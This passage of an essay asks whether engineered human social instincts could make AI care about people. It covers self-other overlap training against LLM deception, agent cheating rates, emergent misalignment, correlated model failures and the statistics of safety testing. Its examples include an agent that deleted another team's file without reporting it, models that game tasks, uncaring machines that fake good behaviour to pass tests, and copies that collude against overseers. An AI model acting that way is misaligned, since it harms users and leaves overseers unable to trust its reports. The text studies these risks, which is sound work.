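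Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare AI to a robot arm, which works with metal and electricity. It doesn't need soft skin or a blood supply, though someone who had seen only human arms might expect it to. A machine could likewise do everything that people do without any kindness. This is compatible with the aeroplane comparison, which shows that designers can sometimes borrow a feature from nature if they understand it, but nobody yet understands caring as well as the Wright brothers understood lift.

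The Wright brothers could also test a glider, repair it and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the problem would be more solvable with many decades of work and unlimited retries, but they don't expect to get either. In Byrnes's scenario, training a brain-like AGI is cheap and fast, which would allow many attempts. But it would be cheap for other groups too, and he expects them to build their own within a year or two at most. He also worries about competition between finished machines, because a ruthlessly selfish one might outdo a generous one. The number of retries a careful team gets could therefore depend mostly on its rivals.

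Engineers could edit the instincts as well as copy them. Byrnes thinks that compassion for friends and pleasure in an enemy's pain come from separate circuits. If so, engineers could remove the pleasure and make the compassion stronger than in any human. This could prevent a great deal of cruelty that the 1% figure leaves out, such as cruelty by people who love their families but hate their neighbours.

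Such edits would probably have side effects. *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* suggests that a machine that can love its neighbour might also have to be able to hate whoever killed her. If the two are inseparable, removing the hatred would weaken the love. Stronger sympathy also brings back the danger of forced bliss. Byrnes thinks engineers may be able to work around the side effects, though he describes the situation as a bit of a mess.

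The 2022 proposal gives another reason for hope, which is that people can criticise their own instincts. Even people who object that human morality is too flawed to copy are using human morality to make that judgment. A machine with the same ability might notice faults its makers left in its instincts. But it would judge them by the values it already had, so a machine that didn't care about people wouldn't see its indifference as a fault.

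### Training a model to treat others like itself

Researchers at the company AE Studio have tried to build something like the shortcut that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) starts from evidence that the brain uses partly the same activity for a person's own feelings and for other people's. It cites studies that found more overlap in people who have performed extreme acts of altruism, and less overlap in response to pain in people with psychopathic traits.

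Their method uses pairs of prompts that are identical except for the person involved. In one prompt, the language model intends to steal an object and has to recommend a room to itself. In the other, a man called Bob intends to steal it and the model has to recommend a room to Bob. The researchers record the model's internal activity at one chosen layer for both prompts and calculate

*D* = average of (*A*<sub>self</sub> − *A*<sub>other</sub>)²

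where each *A* is the list of numbers that makes up that activity. Training then adjusts the model to make *D* smaller, so that it processes the two situations more alike.

To test the result, they put the model in an imaginary house with Bob, now a burglar. One room holds something cheap and another holds something expensive, which both the model and Bob want to steal. Bob asks where the expensive object is. Sending him to the cheap one counts as deception. These are the shares of deceptive answers:

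| Model | Before training | With an instruction to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The trained models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. When the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, the two smaller models always said correctly where Bob would think it was, and the largest did so 95% of the time. Scores on a standard benchmark of general ability stayed the same for the smallest model and dropped slightly for the others. The group also tried the method on simple simulated agents, one of which could lead another into a trap, and reports that it greatly reduced deception.

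The training carried over well to new situations in the two larger models and badly in the smallest, Mistral. In a treasure hunt where the model could mislead a competitor, deceptive answers fell from about 100% to zero in the larger models but stayed at 99.7% in Mistral. In an escape-room story, Mistral still deceived 59% of the time. This doesn't show that the method generally works better in larger models, because there were only three models and they differ in more than size.

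Repeated runs of the same training also gave different results, much as identical twins can turn out differently. The group trained each model five times with different random seeds, and Gemma's results averaged 9.4% with a standard deviation of 7.1 percentage points.

*Reducing LLM deception at scale with self-other overlap fine-tuning* (Carauleanu, de Lucena and colleagues, March 2025) summarised the main results for a wider audience and drew some sharp criticism. One objection is that the outcome may be trivial. A model that wants an expensive object will send itself to the room that contains it. If training makes the model handle the question about Bob in the same way as the question about itself, it will give Bob that answer too, without having become more honest. Vaiana, one of the researchers, replied that this is early work and that the group had claimed only that the method reduces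 deception under the conditions it tested. He compared this to showing that a helicopter can fly, not that it is faster than a jet.

That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it leaves the link with empathy unproven. In Gemma, deception fell by 91 percentage points while the group's original measure of overlap across the model did not change. The researchers then measured a different set of layers, where overlap had increased. The scenario is also an odd test of caring, since a kind person might well lie to a burglar. Processing other people's situations like one's own may help a mind understand those people, and in humans it may be where sympathy starts, but it doesn't by itself give the mind a reason to want them to do well.

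### What the cheating rates of current AI show

Byrnes thinks today's language models, which are not copies of human social instincts, behave tolerably because they learned to imitate people, most of whom are not ruthless. He expects the influence of imitation to shrink as developers rely more on training by reward, or replace language models with something else. Some readers of his essay objected that a model could pick up human-like goals from imitation and keep them as it became more capable. If these readers are right, engineers might get a rough version of human kindness without understanding the circuits behind it.

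We do at least have measured rates of misconduct for current models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, records how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rate, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

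Gray Swan's 0.8% is a share of runs by a single model, while the human 1% is a share of people, so it would be a mistake to compare them directly. Cheating is also different from not caring. A student who cares deeply about her friends may cheat in an exam, and the man who took his neighbour's savings might work honestly whenever it suited him.

The spread does show that AI models have no single rate of misconduct. Google's newer Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5% of runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, although the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8%. Rates can differ several-fold between one company's models, so what developers do probably matters a great deal. Human temperament doesn't change that much from one generation to the next.

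A model's cheating rate also depends on its instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. With no warning, they cheated 33.0% of the time. With a detailed list of forbidden behaviour and a threat of automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned.

Some evidence also supports Byrnes's worry about reward. Faisal describes research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. Rewarding the wrong thing seems to have caused problems beyond the cheating itself. A developer who copied Approval Reward and accidentally rewarded flattery might have the same problem.

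### Can one percent be a floor or a ceiling?

There is little reason to think that a good, well-tested copy of human social instincts would have to fail at least as often as the originals, which fail in about 1% of people. Much of the variation in human callousness comes from inherited differences, which copies of one program don't have. If Mealey's theory is right, some psychopaths exist because cheating helped their ancestors reproduce, and engineers don't need to copy that tendency. They could also leave out spite and discard designs that failed.

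The 1% rate of psychopathy would be a ceiling on the failure rate of engineered social instincts only if engineers did at least as well as human development does. They would be working from a partial understanding of the circuits, in a machine that lacked a human childhood and might have far more power than any person. The 99% of people below the cut-off for psychopathy had the complete set of instincts, and neighbours who could stand up to them.

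So engineered social instincts could fail more or less often than human ones. The first serious attempts would probably fail more often than the human rate of about one in a hundred, because a design can go wrong in many ways and engineers don't yet know most of them. Byrnes is more pessimistic about the scenario he studies, where he is looking for plans that are "merely 'doomed' as opposed to 'super-doomed'". A mature technology could fail far less often than human development does, if its makers had a test of caring they could trust and enough time to use it.

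## What would a one percent failure rate mean across many AI systems?

Suppose engineers copy human social instincts into machines using a method that fails 1% of the time. The real rate could be far higher or lower, but a fixed number makes it possible to calculate how a small risk adds up across many machines. The answer depends on what the 1% is a percentage of, and on whether the machines fail separately or together.

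### What counts as one failure

A failure rate can describe training runs, copies or single decisions. A training run produces one AI system, which the developer can then copy exactly. If 1% of training runs fail, each failed run produces a machine that doesn't care about people, and every copy of that machine starts with the same defect. If 1% of decisions fail, every machine sometimes does something callous. One that made 1,000 decisions a day would do so about ten times a day, and its owner would soon notice. But a machine from a failed run might behave perfectly for years, much as the man in the first example was pleasant to his neighbour for as long as it benefited him.

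The difference matters for research on emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They trained a language model on one narrow task, writing computer code with security holes, and it began to talk about harming people and taking over the world when they asked it about unrelated subjects. *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* (Cooperman, 2026) compares this to psychopathy because a little bad data seems to produce general malice.

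Such models don't always give malicious answers, though. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three models that researchers deliberately made misaligned by training them narrowly on medicine, finance or sport. Each gave 1,344 answers to questions outside its subject, and only 27 to 35% of those answers were misaligned, even though all three models had failed.

Even the rate per answer depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found a rate of 20% on eight questions that the researchers had picked for their interesting answers, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The choice of judge and cut-off also matters, as it does with the PCL-R. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 13 sets of training data and found that models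 with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

The human figure of 1% counts people, each of whom grew up once. Its closest counterpart is the share of training runs that fail.

### A thousand runs or a thousand copies

If each run has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

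1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>

| Independent runs | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1 |
| 69 | 50% | 0.7 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 |
| 299 | 95% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 10 |

Now suppose that the world wants 1,000 machines. Laboratories could train each one separately, or a single laboratory could train one machine and copy it:

| How the 1,000 machines are made | Average number of failures | Chance that none fails | Chance that all fail |
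|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate runs | 10 | 0.004% | Almost zero |
| 10 runs, with 100 machines from each | 10 | 90% | Almost zero |
| 1 run, with 1,000 machines from it | 10 | 99% | 1% |

The average number of failures is ten in every row, so the average alone doesn't show whether copying is safer. That depends on how the harm grows with the number of uncaring machines.

If each uncaring machine steals the same amount of money, the expected loss is the same with copies as with separate runs. If one uncaring machine is enough to cause an irreversible disaster, copying is much safer, because the chance of disaster is 1% with copies and nearly 100% with separate runs. But if 990 caring machines can keep ten uncaring ones under control, separate runs are safer, because they almost eliminate the chance of a thousand uncaring machines at once.

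Humans are like the 1,000 separate runs. At a rate of 1%, about 80 million of the world's eight billion people would be psychopaths, and we can be certain that some exist. Our experience of living with them comes from a world where nearly everyone else is fine, so we can learn very little from it about a world with a 1% chance that everyone is a psychopath.

### Common-cause failure

Nuclear engineers have studied this problem for decades, because a power station relies on backups. Suppose that it has two emergency generators, each with a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both generators fail in one emergency out of 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of all failures have a cause that disables both generators. The chance of losing both is then

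0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108

which is about 11 in 10,000. A third generator would reduce the risk to one in a million if failures were independent. With the shared cause, it would only reduce it from 11 to 10 in 10,000.

Engineers call this common-cause failure, when many units fail at once because they share a defect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) lists a shared design, manufacturer, maintenance routine and environment among the possible causes. One of its examples is an emergency generator that failed because of paint. The other generators might fail too if the same crew painted them.

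Power companies often respond to such an incident by testing the other generators and showing that they work. The Commission doesn't accept this as a reason to lower its estimate of the risk. A bad maintenance routine can ruin one generator this month and another next month, so a successful test today doesn't show that the routine is safe.

The same reasoning applies even more strongly to copies of a machine. If one copy in a thousand betrays its owner, the good behaviour of the other 999 is weak evidence that they are different, because they may not have had the same opportunity yet.

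*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that when several AI agents run on the same model, their agreement can look like confirmation. An owner who asks five copies whether a plan is harmless may get the same wrong answer five times. The problem already affects a large share of AI users, because a small number of models underpin services in healthcare, finance and education, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says there are so few models because few organisations can afford to train them.

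Buying AI systems from several companies would help less than one might expect, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

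The group also simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of applicants. If the employers had picked at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by all 20. With the language models, around 20% were. Some of those people may have been poor candidates, so errors may not explain the whole gap. But an applicant wrongly rejected by one model could not count on the others to correct the mistake.

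*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting companies can overstate how diverse a group of models is, and recommends comparing how the models behave. All this research is about factual errors and judgments of job applicants, and nobody has measured whether failures of caring would also coincide. They might if, for example, every laboratory worked from the same published account of human sympathy, because a mistake in that account would end up in all their models.

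"A 1% failure rate" could mean that a good design goes wrong by bad luck in one training run out of 100, or that there is a 1% chance that the design is bad and every run fails. In the second case, 1,000 separate runs could all fail together, so training 1,000 machines separately gives no more protection than copying one.

### How much repeated runs differ

Researchers can estimate how much luck matters by training a model several times with the same design and data, changing only the random seed (the number that determines the random choices in training).

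McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, did this 100 times with a language model that had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions scored between 83.6 and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then tested them on a kind of sentence that training had not prepared them for. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. The versions scored between 0 and 66.2% on these sentences.

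D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found the same pattern in other kinds of AI (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. They argue that many different solutions do equally well on the training task, so training picks one more or less arbitrarily. The differences appear only in situations that the training didn't cover.

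This would be a serious problem for anyone trying to install caring, because two machines could be equally kind in every situation their trainers thought of and then treat people very differently once they had much more power.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a more recent study, measured harmful behaviour directly. Researchers gave models extra training five times with different seeds and scored how harmful their answers were. In the most extreme case, the score varied noticeably with the seed, from 0.73 to 0.82, but all five versions were clearly unsafe.

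Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models to write insecure code, each with two seeds, and compared them with versions trained on secure code. Two models showed emergent misalignment with both seeds, three with only one, and seven with neither. The three that showed it with only one seed also became worse with the other, by 0.3 to 1.3 points on a ten-point scale, though the change was not statistically significant. For these three models, the seed seems to have affected how bad they became more than whether they became better or worse.

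Luck can also determine whether a remedy works. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested ways of making a model's answers more consistent. The most effective version reduced cheating by 27.7 percentage points on average but increased it in roughly 20% of runs.

Sometimes the results of repeated runs fall into two groups. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, trained an agent that operates a computer to correct one mistake. In five runs, it made the right correction 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the time. In a larger set of ten runs on their hardest task, a run had about a 30% chance of landing in the failing group. The experiment tested competence rather than caring, but it shows that an average can describe a result that hardly any individual run produces.

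*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a twin study of machines. The researchers trained 150 small models and attributed 49% of the variation in how often the models' safeguards failed to training data, 32% to chance in the main training, and 19% to chance in the later safety training. These estimates are imprecise, and the 49% could be anywhere from 12% to 70%.

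Other results suggest that chance matters less. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice with several learning schedules, looking for one that taught the material equally well but left the model better behaved elsewhere. They found none. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* suggests this may be because becoming generally malicious is a more stable and efficient way for a model to fit such data than becoming malicious about only one subject. If training strongly favours a bad solution, nearly every run will reach it.

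*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples. An engineer could easily overlook such a property, and it would affect every run that used the same examples.

The evidence therefore suggests that the results of separate runs are only partly independent. A design far from the boundary between safe and dangerous probably gives the same result almost every time. Luck matters most for designs near that boundary. A risk estimate for 1,000 separate runs should include some chance that they all fail together, since even a small chance can matter. If the 1% risk consists of a 0.5% chance that the design is bad and a 0.5% chance of bad luck in each run, the chance that all 1,000 machines fail is 0.5%. If the runs were fully independent, it would be practically zero.

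### Copies that go on learning

Copies of an AI system are identical only at first. If they keep learning after release, two copies with different owners, such as a hospital and a swindler, will learn different things.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five AI models on text games in which they could cheat. When the models kept a memory of earlier games, those that had cheated tended to cheat again. Two copies of the same model could therefore end up behaving quite differently if only one happened to cheat early on.

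Suppose that the original machine cares about people, but that each copy has a 0.1% chance per year of losing this concern through experience. Among 1,000 copies, an average of one would stop caring each year. The chance of at least one such failure would be 63% in the first year and over 99.99% within ten years. Copying a caring machine would therefore only delay the emergence of a few uncaring machines among many caring ones.

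Developers would have some remedies that parents lack. They could erase a copy's memory, replace the copy with the original every month, or stop it from learning at all. But a machine that forgets everything each month would be less useful, so developers would face pressure to let it learn. They might also combine what all the copies have learned and send it back to each one. This would keep the copies similar, but a harmful lesson from one could spread to the rest.

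### How many runs a test would need

Suppose a laboratory wants to show that its method fails in fewer than 1% of runs. It trains *n* machines, examines each one with a perfect test of caring and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the probability of finding none would be 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. At the usual 95% confidence level, that probability has to be at most 5%, which requires 299 runs. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% requires 2,995 runs.

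After *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this to existing safety tests, treating each of a model's answers as a trial. A model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts could still give one up to 0.57% of the time. With 2,100 prompts, the largest set the paper reviewed, the rate could still be as high as 0.14%.

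Those tests examine one model thoroughly. They can't show how often the training method produces a bad model, just as interviewing one person for a month can't show how common psychopathy is. The laboratory needs separate training runs to measure that, and they are expensive. If each run cost $100 million, 299 runs would cost about $30 billion. Training is cheap in Byrnes's scenario, so the experiment might be feasible there.

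A good method could also fail the experiment. If the true failure rate were 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, the chance of 299 runs without a failure would be only 22%. One failure would not prove the method bad, but the laboratory would then need 473 runs in total, with no other failures, to reach the same conclusion.

Smaller models cost less to test, but the results may be misleading about larger ones. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the only models that became misaligned with both seeds had more than 200 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A laboratory that had trained 299 of the smallest models could easily have found no failures and concluded that its training data was safe.

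In the same research, the misalignment appeared late in training, after the models had learned most of the task. In five of the seven cases, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. A laboratory that examines a model during training might be able to stop before it becomes misaligned, if it can recognise the change.

### When failures imitate success

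No perfect test of caring exists. Suppose that a test catches a share *s* of failed machines and never rejects a good one. If a share *p* of runs fail, the share of failures among the machines that pass is

*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

If *p* is 1%, a test that catches 80% of failures reduces the risk to 0.2%. But a machine with no concern for people may understand what its examiners want to see. If most failures imitate good behaviour and the test catches only 20% of all failures, the risk is still 0.8%.

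A weak test also makes it harder to show that the method works, because the laboratory can't tell whether it has found no failures or has missed them:

| Share of failures that the test catches | Risk in a machine that passes | Runs without a detected failure needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 299 |
| 80% | 0.2% | 373 |
| 20% | 0.8% | 1,497 |
| 0% | 1% | No number is enough |

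The calculation assumes that the laboratory knows how accurate its test is. To find out, it would need machines that it already knew to be uncaring. It could build some deliberately, as researchers do with emergent misalignment, but these may be easier to recognise than machines that went wrong by accident. A test that detects models that openly say they want to take over the world may miss one that keeps quiet about it.

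A second test would help if it caught failures the first one missed. Two independent tests that each catch 80% of failures would reduce a 1% risk to 0.04%. But if the same trick works on both, the risk stays at 0.2%, the same as with one test. Two questionnaires about moral dilemmas would probably have this weakness, because a machine that can work out the approved answers to one can work them out for the other. A questionnaire and an inspection of the machine's internal workings might share fewer weaknesses.

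How much a test helps also depends on how many runs fail. If half of all runs fail and a test catches 80% of the failures, a machine that passes still has a 17% chance of being a failure. A laboratory that has just discarded its tenth bad prototype should worry about the eleventh even if it passes, because the earlier failures suggest that the method is bad.

Rare misbehaviour by individual machines is a separate problem. If a machine does something terrible in one decision out of a million, a test of 10,000 decisions has a 99% chance of missing it. A thousand copies that each make 1,000 decisions a day would do it about once a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict such events. The researchers estimate how likely each test question is to produce the bad behaviour, then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast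 what will happen with many more questions. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested.

This is useful if an AI system's failures are more or less random, but less so if the system behaves well until it can misbehave without being caught. In that case, the probability of misbehavior might be close to zero for every question testers could ask.

### Why societies survive their psychopaths

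People live with a failure rate of up to about 1% because others can usually restrain someone who doesn't care about them. This restraint is far from perfect, since psychopaths account for a disproportionate share of violent incidents in Britain. But psychopaths have not made ordinary life impossible anywhere, apparently mainly because of reputation, law and roughly equal power between people.

Reputation restrains people because someone who cheats his neighbours will still need them later. It could work better on machines in one respect, because if one copy of a machine cheats, every owner of another copy has reason to worry, whereas a man's dishonesty doesn't prove that his brother is dishonest. News of a single betrayal could warn a million people. But reputation does little to restrain someone who can take everything he wants in one step, before anyone is warned, or whose victims never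 find out what he did. A very capable machine might be in that position more often than any swindler.

The law deters people who fear punishment, and it locks up some of those who don't. Prison would not mean much to a machine, but its owner could shut it down, and with enough control over the hardware could shut down every copy. A court could also punish the company that made it, and the threat of a fine gives companies a reason to test their machines even if the machines fear nothing. But fines come after the harm, so they are no use if the harm is great enough to leave no court to impose them. Shutting down every copy would also be hard if hospitals and power stations had come to depend on them.

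Both reputation and law depend on a rough balance of power. A psychopath has one body, has to sleep, and is usually not much cleverer than the people around him. The ninety-nine others can refuse to deal with him, warn each other or call the police. These protections weaken when one side has far more power, even if the people on that side are psychologically normal. The Congolese workers, for example, could not take Leopold's officials to a court that Leopold didn't control.

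Humans might not be able to restrain a machine much more capable than they were, but other machines might. If 1,000 separately trained machines had similar abilities and ten of them didn't care about people, the other 990 would be in much the same position as the human majority is with psychopaths. They would have to notice the problem, which is less likely if all the machines have similar blind spots, and care enough to act.

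The uncaring machines might also cooperate better than human psychopaths, who have no particular reason to be loyal to one another. Ten copies of one machine that all wanted the same outcome would have little to gain by cheating each other. If all 1,000 machines came from a single failed training run, they could be just as united, and no caring machines would be left to oppose them.
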